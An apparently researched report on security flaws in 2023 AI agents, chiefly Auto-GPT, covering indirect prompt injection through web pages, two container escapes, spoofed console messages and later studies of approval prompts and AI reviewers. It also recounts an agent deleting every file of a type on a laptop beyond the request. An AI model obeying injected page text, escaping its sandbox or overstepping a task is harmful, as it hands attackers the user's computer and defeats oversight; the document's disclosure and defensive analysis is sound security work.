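# Security flaws in the open-source AI agents of 2023, and how they were handled

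## What the agents of 2023 could do, and how software flaws are reported

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as browsing the web or running code, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. In spring 2023 programmers began to publish agents that anyone could download and run on a home computer. Developers could also build their own with agent frameworks, which are libraries and tools for building agents and other applications that use a language model. Security researchers soon found flaws in both. An attacker could use a web page to make an agent run the attacker's code, and some of the barriers meant to contain that code failed. The projects were weeks or months old, and volunteers wrote much of the code. The maintainers had to handle the reports through a disclosure system that had developed around conventional software.

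### The projects of spring 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT (later AutoGPT) to the code-hosting site GitHub on 30 March 2023, as Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). A user typed in a goal, and the program used a model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, to split the goal into steps and carry them out. The developers called the program experimental on the project's front page (Significant Gravitas, *Auto-GPT*) and warned that the development version might often be broken.

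Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, created BabyAGI. He told Kahn that he was not primarily a software developer and was surprised when others began running his code. BabyAGI created tasks, put them in order and executed them in a loop. In the original version, executing a task produced an answer that the program did not act on. LangChain's documentation page *BabyAGI* includes an example without tools, which produces a list of tasks and no concrete results. An attacker can do little with such a program, but other developers soon published versions that could act on the internet.

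LangChain is a framework that supplies ready-made parts for connecting a model to documents, databases and other programs. Harrison Chase wrote it as a side project and released it on 24 October 2022. It was then a single package of perhaps 800 lines, he recalls in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025). By April 2023 it had more than 350 contributors and $10 million from investors, according to LangChain's *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark* (2023).

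Auto-GPT spread faster than LangChain or BabyAGI, as measured by GitHub stars, which users give to projects as public bookmarks. On 2 April 2023, Auto-GPT had 2,104 stars and LangChain had 19,350 (Changelog Nightly, *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!*, 2023). Thirteen days later, Auto-GPT had 67,717 and BabyAGI had 9,277 (Tech Garden, *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases*, 2023). *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-GPT gained 111,967 stars in April, its first full month. That is well over half of the roughly 187,900 stars it had on 1 November 2026 (Star History, *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*, 2026).

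GitHub stars are an unreliable measure of attention. Zhang and colleagues flagged 16.8% of AutoGPT's stars as anomalous, based on signs such as brand-new accounts, empty profiles and sudden bursts, though they note that real excitement also comes in bursts. Code contributions are a better guide to who was working with a project. By March 2026, AutoGPT had 1,716 contributors and LangChain had 5,362, or roughly 9 and 41 per thousand stars. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2023) already placed LangChain among the site's leading projects by number of contributors. None of these figures measures installations, so the number of people whose computers were exposed to the early flaws remains unknown.

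Popularity also brought more code than the maintainers could check. The AutoGPT team counted more than 460 contributors in *The Future of Work* (Richards and Naihin, 2023), a conference talk given about six months after the launch. In the early days, a pull request (a proposed change to the code) arrived every two hours. Silen Naihin, one of the project's engineers, said, "We had no way to know whether the pull requests were good". LangChain reported over 400 issues and 100 open pull requests in April 2023.

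Kahn reported that people used the agents to research products, prepare podcasts, and write and debug software. The agents also wandered off task, repeated themselves endlessly and ran up bills with OpenAI. Kahn's article lists those bills among the dangers, along with fraud by ill-intentioned users and unwanted purchases, but does not mention the danger that an outsider might take over a well-meaning user's agent.

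### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when a botanical garden opens on Sundays and save the answer in a text file. The task is invented, but the steps follow Auto-GPT's design in June 2023, as the security firm Positive Security described it in *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023).

Auto-GPT first expands the request into a longer text that gives the model a role, goals, the commands it may use and the format its replies must follow. Version 0.4.2 offered twenty commands by default, including searching the web, opening a website, reading, writing and deleting files, running Python code, and starting further agents. The program sends the expanded text to the model, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

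The model replies in the required format, with some sentences of reasoning followed by the name of one command and its details. Here the command is to open a website, and the details are the garden's address and the question about Sundays. Nothing has happened on the user's computer yet. Ordinary code in Auto-GPT reads the reply, picks out the command and displays it in an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses it. Users could also approve several steps in advance, or switch on a "continuous mode" in which the program carried out every command immediately.

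Once the user agrees, Auto-GPT fetches the page, has a model summarise it in light of the question, and adds the summary to the conversation. That completes one turn. The program then sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model finds the opening time in it and names the next command, which is to write a file. In one more turn, the model reports that the task is complete.

Nobody set this sequence of steps in advance. LangChain distinguished between a "chain", in which the developer fixes the steps, and an agent, in which the language model chooses them as it goes. An agent can therefore adapt when a garden publishes its hours on a different page from the one expected, but whoever writes the page can also influence what the program does next.

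### Instructions and data in the same text

Conventional software can keep its instructions separate from the data it works on. A well-built shop website sends its database a fixed query and passes the customer's name separately, as a value. If a customer types a database command into the name field, the database treats it as a name and does not run it. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the developer's rules, the user's goal and the summary of a web page as one run of text, and must judge from wording and layout alone which parts are instructions. In *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, NVIDIA's security team described this as a failure to separate "control" from "data", contrary to standard security practice.

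Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. NVIDIA gives the harmless example of a customer who, instead of asking a shoe shop's chatbot about running shoes, tells it to insult the user. The chatbot very probably obeys. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives through a web page, file or message that the model reads. Someone who can edit the botanical garden's website could add a passage addressed to the model, and the agent would read it when looking up the opening hours. This attacker needs no access to the user's computer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks this position as the most constrained an attacker can hold, but also as highly realistic.

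Who is harmed depends on whether the injection is direct or indirect. A person who types hostile instructions into an agent on their own laptop endangers only that laptop. Direct injection becomes serious when the application runs on someone else's server, as a public website built with LangChain does. Indirect injection endangers the person running the agent, even if their request was harmless.

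In 2023 neither researchers nor developers expected prompt injection to be solved. NVIDIA wrote that it could not be effectively mitigated, and Naihin told the conference audience that it "will always be there". There are more defences now. Kim and colleagues, reviewing work published up to October 2025, counted 60 methods, but they still describe gaps in the protection of real agents. NVIDIA advised treating everything a model produces as potentially malicious, and as under the control of anyone who could get text into the model's input. A developer who accepts this stops relying on the model to refuse malicious instructions and checks what the rest of the system permits.

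### The model, the framework and the machine

Kim and colleagues define an agent as a hybrid of AI models and traditional software, and divide it into models, memory, tools and an outside environment. Three broader layers are enough to locate the flaws of 2023.

The model takes in text and returns text, and its characteristic failure is that it follows instructions in the wrong text. Auto-GPT's maintainers could change the wording they sent to GPT-4, but they could not repair GPT-4 itself.

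The framework code around the model assembles the prompt, interprets the reply, displays the approval prompt, checks file names and runs the commands. Auto-GPT had its own framework code, while LangChain supplies such code to other developers. Like any software, this code can contain programming mistakes, which maintainers can correct in a new release.

The framework carries out commands on a laptop or server. The machine's files, passwords and network connection, and any limits its owner has set, determine how much damage a command can do. The user or the company running the application controls much of this, whatever the maintainers recommend.

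*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that must both hold for an attacker to take over an application that runs model-written code. The first is that developers cannot reliably constrain what the model writes, and the second is that the framework runs it without proper checks in an unprotected environment. Since developers have little control over the model, the practical remedy is to add checks to the framework and protect the machine that runs the code.

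Limits on those two layers are useful even when there is no attacker. Naihin described a user who asked an open-source agent to delete one type of file from a particular folder. The agent deleted every file of that type on the laptop. Yet in the same talk Naihin argued that agents would need "root access", meaning unrestricted control of a computer, to do what people can do. Such programs are hard to secure mainly because an attacker who steers an agent gains the same access that makes it useful.

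### Code execution, sandboxes and file paths

Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. It is among the worst outcomes a flaw can have, since the code can usually do whatever the hijacked program could do, such as reading private files or installing more software. Auto-GPT ran model-written Python by design, so running code was not in itself a fault. The important questions are whether an outsider chose the code and what the code could access.

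A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to stop code from affecting anything outside it. The agents of 2023 mostly relied on containers for this, usually ones made with the program Docker. A container is a packaged, partly isolated environment for running software. The isolation is partial because a container normally shares the core of the operating system with the computer it runs on and can use any folder that its start-up settings share with it. Careless settings can undo most of the protection. A sandbox escape occurs when code reaches files or privileges outside the sandbox or container meant to hold it.

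Liu and colleagues argue that traditional sandboxes are too bulky for lightweight applications, and that strict limits can break functions the framework is supposed to offer. These drawbacks help explain why some developers did not use sandboxes.

Path traversal is a flaw that lets a crafted file name reach a folder that should be off limits. By default, Auto-GPT restricted its file commands to one folder, the workspace. To enforce a rule like that, a program has to work out where a file name leads, because the name may contain steps up into the folders above. If the program skips this check, a file that should go in the workspace can replace a file elsewhere on the disk. The consequences are worst when the computer later runs the replaced file.

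### From private report to public record

If a researcher publishes a flaw as soon as they find it, they warn the software's users but also tell attackers about it before a fix exists. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes it after the maintainer has had time to fix it. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the maintainer cannot delay publication forever.

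The fix comes with a security advisory, a notice that describes what is vulnerable, in which versions, and what fixes it. Users then have to install the new version themselves, and those running the software on a home computer may do so late or never. The fix may also be incomplete, blocking the example in the report but leaving the underlying flaw exploitable in another way.

Three standard labels usually accompany an advisory:

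- A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. It consists of a year and a serial number. CVE-2023-37275, for instance, stands for a flaw that let attackers fake Auto-GPT's console messages. The American nonprofit MITRE runs the catalogue, and approved organisations, GitHub among them, can assign numbers. The identifier lets advisories, security scanners and news reports refer to the same flaw, and carries no judgement of how serious it is.
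- A CVSS score (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, calculated from the vulnerability's stated properties, such as whether an attack works over a network. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. A flaw in LangChain's component for solving maths problems received 9.8.
- A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry names the type of mistake. Path traversal is CWE-22 and code injection is CWE-94, whatever the product.

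The procedure depends on a private channel and a maintainer with time to answer. The flaw in LangChain's maths component was first reported to the maintainers on 30 January 2023 in a public GitHub post, which attackers could also read. Two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA, which had found the flaw independently, requested a CVE at the end of March, citing the flaw's severity and the lack of an immediate fix.

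## Auto-GPT: from a web page to the user's computer

On 7 June 2023, researchers at Positive Security began experimenting with Auto-GPT. Within a week they had written a web page that could make the agent run their code, and found a way for that code to break out of its container and control the user's computer. They reported the problems privately on 14 June. Five days later the project released a new version, in which the researchers found another escape. Each escape affected only one way of installing the program and required the user to approve a command and later restart Auto-GPT.

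### Steering the agent

In the researchers' demonstration, a user asked Auto-GPT to summarise the text on a website that the researchers controlled. They had added instructions for the model that human visitors could not see. Browsing was the most direct way to get an outsider's text into the agent's conversation. Auto-GPT could also land on a hostile page that the user had never mentioned, because it tended to search the web whenever it met an error, even on tasks that did not need the internet. With plugins (optional add-ons), it could also read incoming email, which would let an attacker write to it directly.

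The researchers found GPT-4 "trivially easy" to persuade but hard to direct precisely. When the page gave a reason for running a particular script, the model often ignored the script and wrote its own. Auto-GPT's summaries of web pages were a bigger obstacle because they lost the exact wording of the instructions, but the researchers found two ways around this. They reported a success rate above 90% after about a day's work on the text, but did not publish the number of attempts.

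GPT-4 sometimes blocked one step of the attack. The researchers' short script was meant to download a longer one and run it, but GPT-4 sometimes rewrote the short script so that it only displayed the download. It left the script alone when the researchers wrote the same step differently, so maintainers could hardly rely on this behavior as a safeguard. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had learned from its training data to avoid one notorious programming function and did not understand the wider security risk.

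### Running the code

With the default settings, running Python was the most powerful thing an attacker could make Auto-GPT do. Shell commands, which control the operating system directly, were off unless the user turned them on, and the ordinary file commands could reach only the workspace. In version 0.4.0, the agent needed one command to write a Python file and another to run it, but version 0.4.1 added a single command that did both.

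The user still had to approve these commands unless continuous mode was on. In the demonstration, a trusting user reads the agent's three-step plan and approves the steps in advance, and the agent then departs from the plan. The researchers also found that an attacker could fake some of the program's console messages, which might help persuade the user to approve a command.

So far Auto-GPT had worked as its developers intended. It had read a page, written a file and run it. How much damage the code could do depended on where it ran.

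### The safer-looking set-up

People could run Auto-GPT inside a Docker container or directly on their computer. The direct set-up isolated Python code better, although the container looks safer. In the direct set-up, Auto-GPT started a clean, temporary container for the model's Python code. That code could use the workspace but could not read the user's OpenAI key, the secret string that lets a program run up charges on the user's account. In the container set-up, the model's code ran in the same container as Auto-GPT.

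Positive Security called this "ironic", since users would expect the Docker version to provide more isolation, yet it gave hostile code more to work with inside the container. The direct set-up was better only for Python, though. If the user enabled shell commands, they ran on the computer without a sandbox.

### A container that could rewrite its own settings

CVE-2023-37273 affected the container set-up. Docker can read a container's settings from a start-up file, which lists the folders the container may use and its privileges. Anyone who can change that file can control how isolated the container is, so code inside the container must not be able to write to it.

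Auto-GPT's source code included a Docker start-up file in the main project folder. The file's settings gave the container write access to that whole folder, so code inside the container could replace the file and change the container's limits. Docker reads the settings only when it starts a container, so an attacker's changes would take effect at the next start. They could then give the attacker control of the user's computer.

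The researchers' code shut Auto-GPT down after changing the file, so users had to restart it to continue. Few would have found that suspicious. In a reply to the project's announcement *Auto-GPT v0.4.3*, a user who ran the program in Docker described the previous versions as "plagued by crashes".

The flaw exposed only people who had downloaded the source code and built the container from it. The official instructions gave users a different start-up file. According to a later edition of those instructions, AutoGPT shares only a data folder and a log folder with the container by default. Positive Security thought it likely that some people, especially developers, used the file in the source code instead, but nobody counted them.

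The maintainers fixed the flaw by making the start-up file and the Dockerfile (the instructions for building the container) read-only from inside the container. In their GitHub advisory, they also explained how to make the same change by hand without upgrading. The fix closed the reported route, but the rest of the project folder remained shared and writable. A user who had read the advisory later opened a GitHub issue pointing out that the start-up file still shared the whole folder, and suggested sharing only what Auto-GPT needed to save, such as data and logs. That would have been the sounder fix, because the maintainers would not have had to foresee which files an attacker might want to change. But it would have taken more work if, as the user suspected, the program saved other things in the main folder.

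### A file name that nobody checked

CVE-2023-37274 affected the direct set-up and removed its advantage over the container. The flaw came from the new command for running Python in one step. The contributor erik-megarad (2023) proposed the command in *Add command for directly executing python code* on 5 June, two days before Positive Security began its tests, to save time and money. The contributor wrote that Auto-GPT "very, very frequently" tried to run Python and usually needed three steps: trying to run a file that probably did not exist, writing the file, and running it. The contributor estimated an efficiency gain of more than 200% for most tasks.

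In the proposal's example, the model supplied only the code, and Auto-GPT saved it under a fixed name. By the time a maintainer merged the change on 9 June, the command also let the model choose the file name, so a web page that steered the model could determine the name too.

The file name mattered because Auto-GPT saved the code before starting the temporary container, which restricted only what the code could do when it ran. Unlike the ordinary file commands, the new command did not check that the name led to the workspace, so an attacker could use path traversal to replace other Python files on the computer, including Auto-GPT's own. If the attacker replaced one of Auto-GPT's files, the new code ran outside any container the next time the user started the program.

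Several people had looked at the proposal before the merge. The contributor had written an automated test and tried the command by hand, and the project's checklist for new code included a line about considering risks. On the day of the merge, one maintainer asked about the file-name setting, but only why it was called "basename" rather than "filename". A basename is a file name without any folders, and the command would have been safe from this attack if the code had enforced that.

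The maintainers fixed the check in version 0.4.3. In their GitHub advisory, they recommended that people who could not upgrade run Auto-GPT in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose files the user could lose without serious harm. Two releases later, they moved the file path check into code that different commands could share, according to AutoGPT's *Releases*. Shared code makes it less likely that someone adding a command will forget the check.

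The conditions for the two escapes were as follows.

| | CVE-2023-37273 | CVE-2023-37274 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Container built from the downloaded source code | Auto-GPT started directly on the computer with the supplied scripts |
| Versions | All before 0.4.3 | 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 |
| Boundary that failed | The container could write to its own start-up file | Auto-GPT could save the model's code outside the workspace |
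| User approval | Needed to run the attacker's code, unless continuous mode was on | Needed for the new Python command, unless continuous mode was on |
| Restart | Needed | Needed |
| Fix | Start-up file and Dockerfile became read-only | Auto-GPT checks the file name before saving |

The table's affected versions for CVE-2023-37274 are based on which release introduced the command. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, instead marks every release from 0.1.0 onwards as affected. Someone still running version 0.4.0 would get a false warning about this flaw, but the advice to upgrade would still be right because of the container escape.

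### Three weeks of repairs and notices

The sequence of events in 2023 was:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | A maintainer merges the new Python command, including the unchecked file name |
| 14 June | Positive Security reports the code execution, the container escape and the fake console messages; the Auto-GPT team confirms receipt |
| 19 June | The project releases versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 |
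| 20 June | Positive Security reports the unchecked file name by email; a security channel opens on the project's Discord chat server |
| 21 June | The maintainers merge the fix for the file name |
| 26 June | They merge the fix for the container escape |
| 27 June | They merge the fix for the fake console messages |
| 28 June | The project releases version 0.4.3 with these fixes |
| 29 June | Positive Security publishes its findings |
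| 10 July | The maintainers publish security advisories |
| 13 July | The CVE records appear |

Auto-GPT depended on volunteers, but its maintainers fixed both flaws quickly. They merged the fix for the file name one day after the report, and the fix for the container escape after 12 days. Users could install both within two weeks of the first report, well before the usual 90-day deadline.

The project was much less prepared to receive the report. Positive Security sent it through the project's contact form and to the founder's email address. The researchers could not discuss the flaws with the maintainers until the Discord channel opened six days later. In the meantime, the project released a version that still allowed the container escape and introduced the unchecked file name.

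The new command was already in the code when the first report arrived, so the timing of that release does not show that the maintainers introduced a new flaw while repairing the old ones. But the team knew from 14 June that a web page could make the agent run Python, and five days later it released a command that made running Python easier. It would have been reasonable to review the command again first. If the people preparing the release had not seen the report, an established security channel might have brought it to them, but it would not have alerted them to the file name flaw, which nobody had yet reported.

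The project told its users little about the security fixes. It presented version 0.4.3 as a "maintenance release" with five highlights, including better summaries and more accurate cost estimates, none of which concerned security. The fixes appeared further down, among 33 changes, and the fix for the unchecked file name was titled "Fix up Python execution commands". The three people who replied to the announcement wrote about crashes, summaries and an error message.

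Maintainers sometimes have good reason to keep quiet about a fix until users have upgraded, but here that reason lasted one day. On 29 June, Positive Security published a full account with working examples, from which anyone could learn how to attack the older versions. The maintainers published their advisories 11 days later. According to MITRE's record of the container escape (2023), GitHub reserved the identifier on 29 June and published the record on 13 July. During those two weeks, anyone relying on a scanner that checks software against CVE records would have received no warning. A short security notice in the 28 June release would have taken the maintainers little effort and reached the users who read the release notes.

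### What version 0.4.3 left open

Version 0.4.3 fixed the two escapes and the fake console messages, three of the five problems Positive Security listed. The blocklist for shell commands remained easy to bypass. The researchers saw no easy fix and advised users not to rely on the blocklist for protection against attackers.

The remaining problem was prompt injection, which had made the whole attack possible and which the researchers knew of no reliable way to prevent. They considered a proposal that the programmer Simon Willison had published in April 2023. He suggested dividing the work between two models, one that reads untrusted text but cannot act and another that can act but never sees that text. The researchers judged that Auto-GPT could not adopt this design, because the model that chooses the next command has to see the result of the last one.

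The objection is strong for a general-purpose agent. A developer could avoid the problem with a narrower program in which the web page fills in a value but never affects the choice of the next step, but that program would not be a general-purpose agent like Auto-GPT.

After version 0.4.3, a hostile page could still get its code to run if the user approved the command, but the code could no longer use either of the two known ways out of its container. Researchers who later tested version 0.4.7 found no exploitable flaw in it. That result is consistent with prompt injection still being possible, because Auto-GPT runs approved Python inside a container by design.

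There are no recorded attacks on real users through either escape. In October 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added an assessment to MITRE's record of the container escape and marked exploitation as "none". This is weak evidence that nobody tried, because the affected users were mostly individuals at home, who might not have noticed an intrusion or known where to report one.

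### Security practice after 2023

In 2024 researchers found a different route from a web page to the user's computer. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-1879* (2024), AutoGPT 0.5.0 accepted instructions through a network interface without adequate protection against requests from other websites. If a person running AutoGPT visited a malicious site, the site could send commands to the program through that person's browser, and the attacker did not have to deceive the language model. This is an ordinary web security mistake, known as cross-site request forgery, which developers can prevent with standard checks.

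By then researchers could send reports to huntr, a website that pays them for finding flaws, which was better than using a contact form. It paid $450 for the 2024 report and $900 for another about AutoGPT's blocked commands. Its page for AutoGPT lists 6 days for a first response, 25 for a review and 88 for a fix. The June 2023 fixes were much faster, but a small group made them while dealing with one firm, whereas huntr's figures cover many reports.

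The project reorganised its security work in 2025. That March, three members of the team attended GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, a training programme for maintainers. In a post about the programme, AutoGPT (2025) acknowledged that its security policies had been "unprepared to handle the most serious responses from security researchers". The team rewrote its policy and its plan for fixing flaws, and set up regular scans of the code and containers for known problems. With help from GitHub's security staff, it also repaired flaws in the project's automated code-handling processes that could have allowed an intrusion. It listed more than 20 further tasks for later. This is the team's own account, but it is unusually frank for a company blog, and it confirms that the improvised handling of 2023 was not an isolated case.

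By then the team's main product was the AutoGPT Platform, on which users assemble agents from ready-made components called blocks. The Platform runs on a server and can have many users, so it has to protect them from one another as well as from outsiders. Its version numbering started over, separately from that of the 2023 program.

Many of the Platform's flaws are also common in other web applications. OSV's *CVE-2025-53944* describes a missing check that let any logged-in user read the results of other people's agents. OSV's *CVE-2025-31491* describes a flaw that could leak a user's login details when one website redirected the Platform to another, and its *CVE-2024-10457* (2025) describes blocks that an attacker could use to send requests into a private network. According to vuln.today's *Autogpt Platform*, the Platform also logged secret keys in plain text until the maintainers fixed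 this in version 0.6.46.

Two other flaws allowed remote code execution. OSV's *CVE-2025-1040* (2025) describes one, in a block that passed users' text to a templating engine, a tool that fills values into standard documents. The engine could treat parts of the text as instructions and run them on the server. The maintainers fixed this in Platform version 0.4.0.

The more revealing flaw, made public in January 2026, involved a block in the Platform that could install new blocks by writing Python code to the server and running it. The developers had marked the block as disabled. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Agpt package* explains that the code that ran blocks did not check this mark, so any logged-in user could still use the block. On a default installation that allowed sign-ups, attackers could create the account they needed. GitHub's advisory (2026) listed no patched version of the affected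 Python package. As with the unchecked file name of 2023, the developers had a rule that would have stopped the attack, but one part of the code did not apply it.

The effect of the 2025 reforms is hard to judge from public records, because a longer list of CVEs can mean either that a program has become less safe or that more people are examining it and the maintainers are publishing more. *significant-gravitas autogpt Vulnerabilities* lists 29 records for AutoGPT since 2023. None is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

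The speed of repair is a better test, and the evidence on it is less favourable. Among the dozen flaws in vuln.today's *Autogpt*, five that let an attacker fill up the server's disk have CVE numbers from 2025. The maintainers fixed these five in version 0.6.63, although version 0.6.46, many releases earlier, already contained the fix for a flaw numbered in 2026. The year in a CVE number normally shows when someone reserved or published it, so the five repairs probably took many months. The team may reasonably have put other work first, since filling a disk is less serious than taking over a computer.

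The program that Positive Security attacked is now called AutoGPT Classic, and its code is still in the project's public repository. The maintainers warn in the documentation's *Introduction* that they do not support it "from a security perspective". They will not update the software it depends on or fix problems that people find in it, though they will try to accept contributed features that pass the project's automated tests.

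## Auto-GPT: approval prompts, spoofed messages and blocked commands

Auto-GPT had two controls that could stop a harmful command before it ran. By default, the user had to approve each command. Users who let the program run shell commands could also set up a blocklist, which forbade the listed commands and allowed all others. Both controls relied on the command's text, which the user read on the screen to work out what the command would do and the program checked against the blocklist.

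### One step, several steps or all of them

Before each approval prompt, Auto-GPT displayed the model's reasoning and a short plan. The user could approve just the next command, or add a number to approve that many commands in advance. Continuous mode removed the prompts. The *Usage* page of the project's documentation marked this mode "NOT recommended" and warned that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". AutoGPT still lists continuous mode as an option in the Classic program.

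Positive Security explained that the developers built Auto-GPT around user approval because it could go off track. A user can often notice this without technical knowledge, for example when an agent asked to find a garden's opening hours starts reading about fertiliser. Spotting an attack is harder, because the user may have to read Python code and work out what it would do. The researchers pointed out that the design made the user responsible for reviewing every action that thoroughly.

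Approving commands in advance weakened the control further. A user who saw a sensible three-step plan might approve three steps, but this approved the model's next three commands whether or not they followed the plan. The model chose again after each result, so if the first step was to open a web page, the user had also approved two commands that the model would choose after reading whatever the page's author had put there.

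The plan could also fail without an attacker, because Auto-GPT often responded to an error by searching the web. Positive Security advised users not to approve commands in advance. The developers could have made the program stop whenever the next command differed from the plan, but the agent changed course so often that users would have lost much of the convenience of advance approval.

A setting described in the documentation gave firmer control by disabling whole groups of commands, including those that run code. Someone who only wanted web pages summarised could use it and never have to judge whether a Python script was safe to run.

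### Colour codes in the console

Users who review commands also need to know which text on the screen comes from the program itself. Auto-GPT ran in a text-only console and used colour to distinguish types of system message. According to the maintainers' GitHub advisory, *GHSA-r7f7-qrrv-3fjh*, these included messages that were "crucial for the user to review and control" what the program ran.

A console applies colour codes embedded in the text without displaying them, so anyone whose text reaches the console unfiltered can change how the screen looks. Prompt injection exploits a similar weakness, since in both cases instructions and data arrive in the same stream.

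In CVE-2023-37275, the codes came from an outside source, such as a web page, that could get the model to repeat them in encoded form in its reply. Auto-GPT then decoded the reply and printed parts of it as the model's "thinking process", and the console executed the codes. Positive Security identified this as a possible way to spoof the console, making untrusted text look like a genuine message from the program. For example, a fake system message might tell the user to approve the next several commands.

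The researchers' published example turned the text of a plan green. They had trouble making the model repeat an exact string in the right part of its reply, and they failed to find a more reliable and extensive method. They showed that outside text could control the colours that marked official messages, but not that anyone could produce a convincing fake. The title of the CVE record, which calls the system logs "spoofable", is stronger than what they demonstrated.

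The low severity ratings fit what the researchers demonstrated. OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023) gives a score of 3.1, and Aqua Security (2023) lists a score of 4.3 from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs. The scores differ only in the assumed difficulty of the attack. Both reflect a small effect on the integrity of information and none on its secrecy. A convincing fake message would have been more serious, because a user who believed it might have approved the attacker's code.

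The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.4.3. Developers of conventional software also fail to filter display codes out of text that other people can influence. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists a 2026 flaw of this kind in the team-chat program Mattermost that allowed fake prompts on an administrator's console. Corgea's *GitHub Actions log output in `gh run view`* describes another in GitHub's command-line tool, with a severity score of 3.5. Developers know how to prevent this mistake, unlike prompt injection.

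### How closely people review

Even a trustworthy console protects only users who read it. The best measurements of how people review agents' actions are from 2026 and cover newer agents, mostly coding agents.

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its users accepted 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do not approve everything. But they may have rejected plans because they wanted to build the software differently, so this figure is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

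Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in an approval prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%).

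Anthropic also tested its "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them.

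The experiment probably overstates how careless people are on their own computers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, because they were just as low at the start.

Survey evidence also suggests that developers review agents' actions inconsistently. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

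Developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote were hardly more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

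Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make people more careful, though it does not prove that awareness causes carelessness.

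Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

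Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. People also tend to overestimate their own diligence, so actual review may be worse than the volunteers reported.

Some approval prompts give even a careful reader too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, with some overlap, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a script, for instance, may give only the script's name. In Auto-GPT 0.4.0, the command for running a Python file also contained only the file name, so a user who had skimmed the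 previous step, when the agent wrote the file, would not see the code when approving the command.

### The case for asking

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the strongest experimental support for approval prompts. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

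| How the assistant got permission | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 34 | 60% |
| An AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 44 | 54% |
| The user set rules in advance | 35 | 40% |

People who decided on every action blocked the most but still approved 94% of the necessary actions. Their most common mistake, a mild one, was letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they allowed 88% of the time. They approved the other six unrequested actions only about a third of the time.

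Rules set in advance did worse mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving the decision for later. When the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan did not establish why they approved so many. The comparison is also less reliable than a fully randomised experiment, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the third group only.

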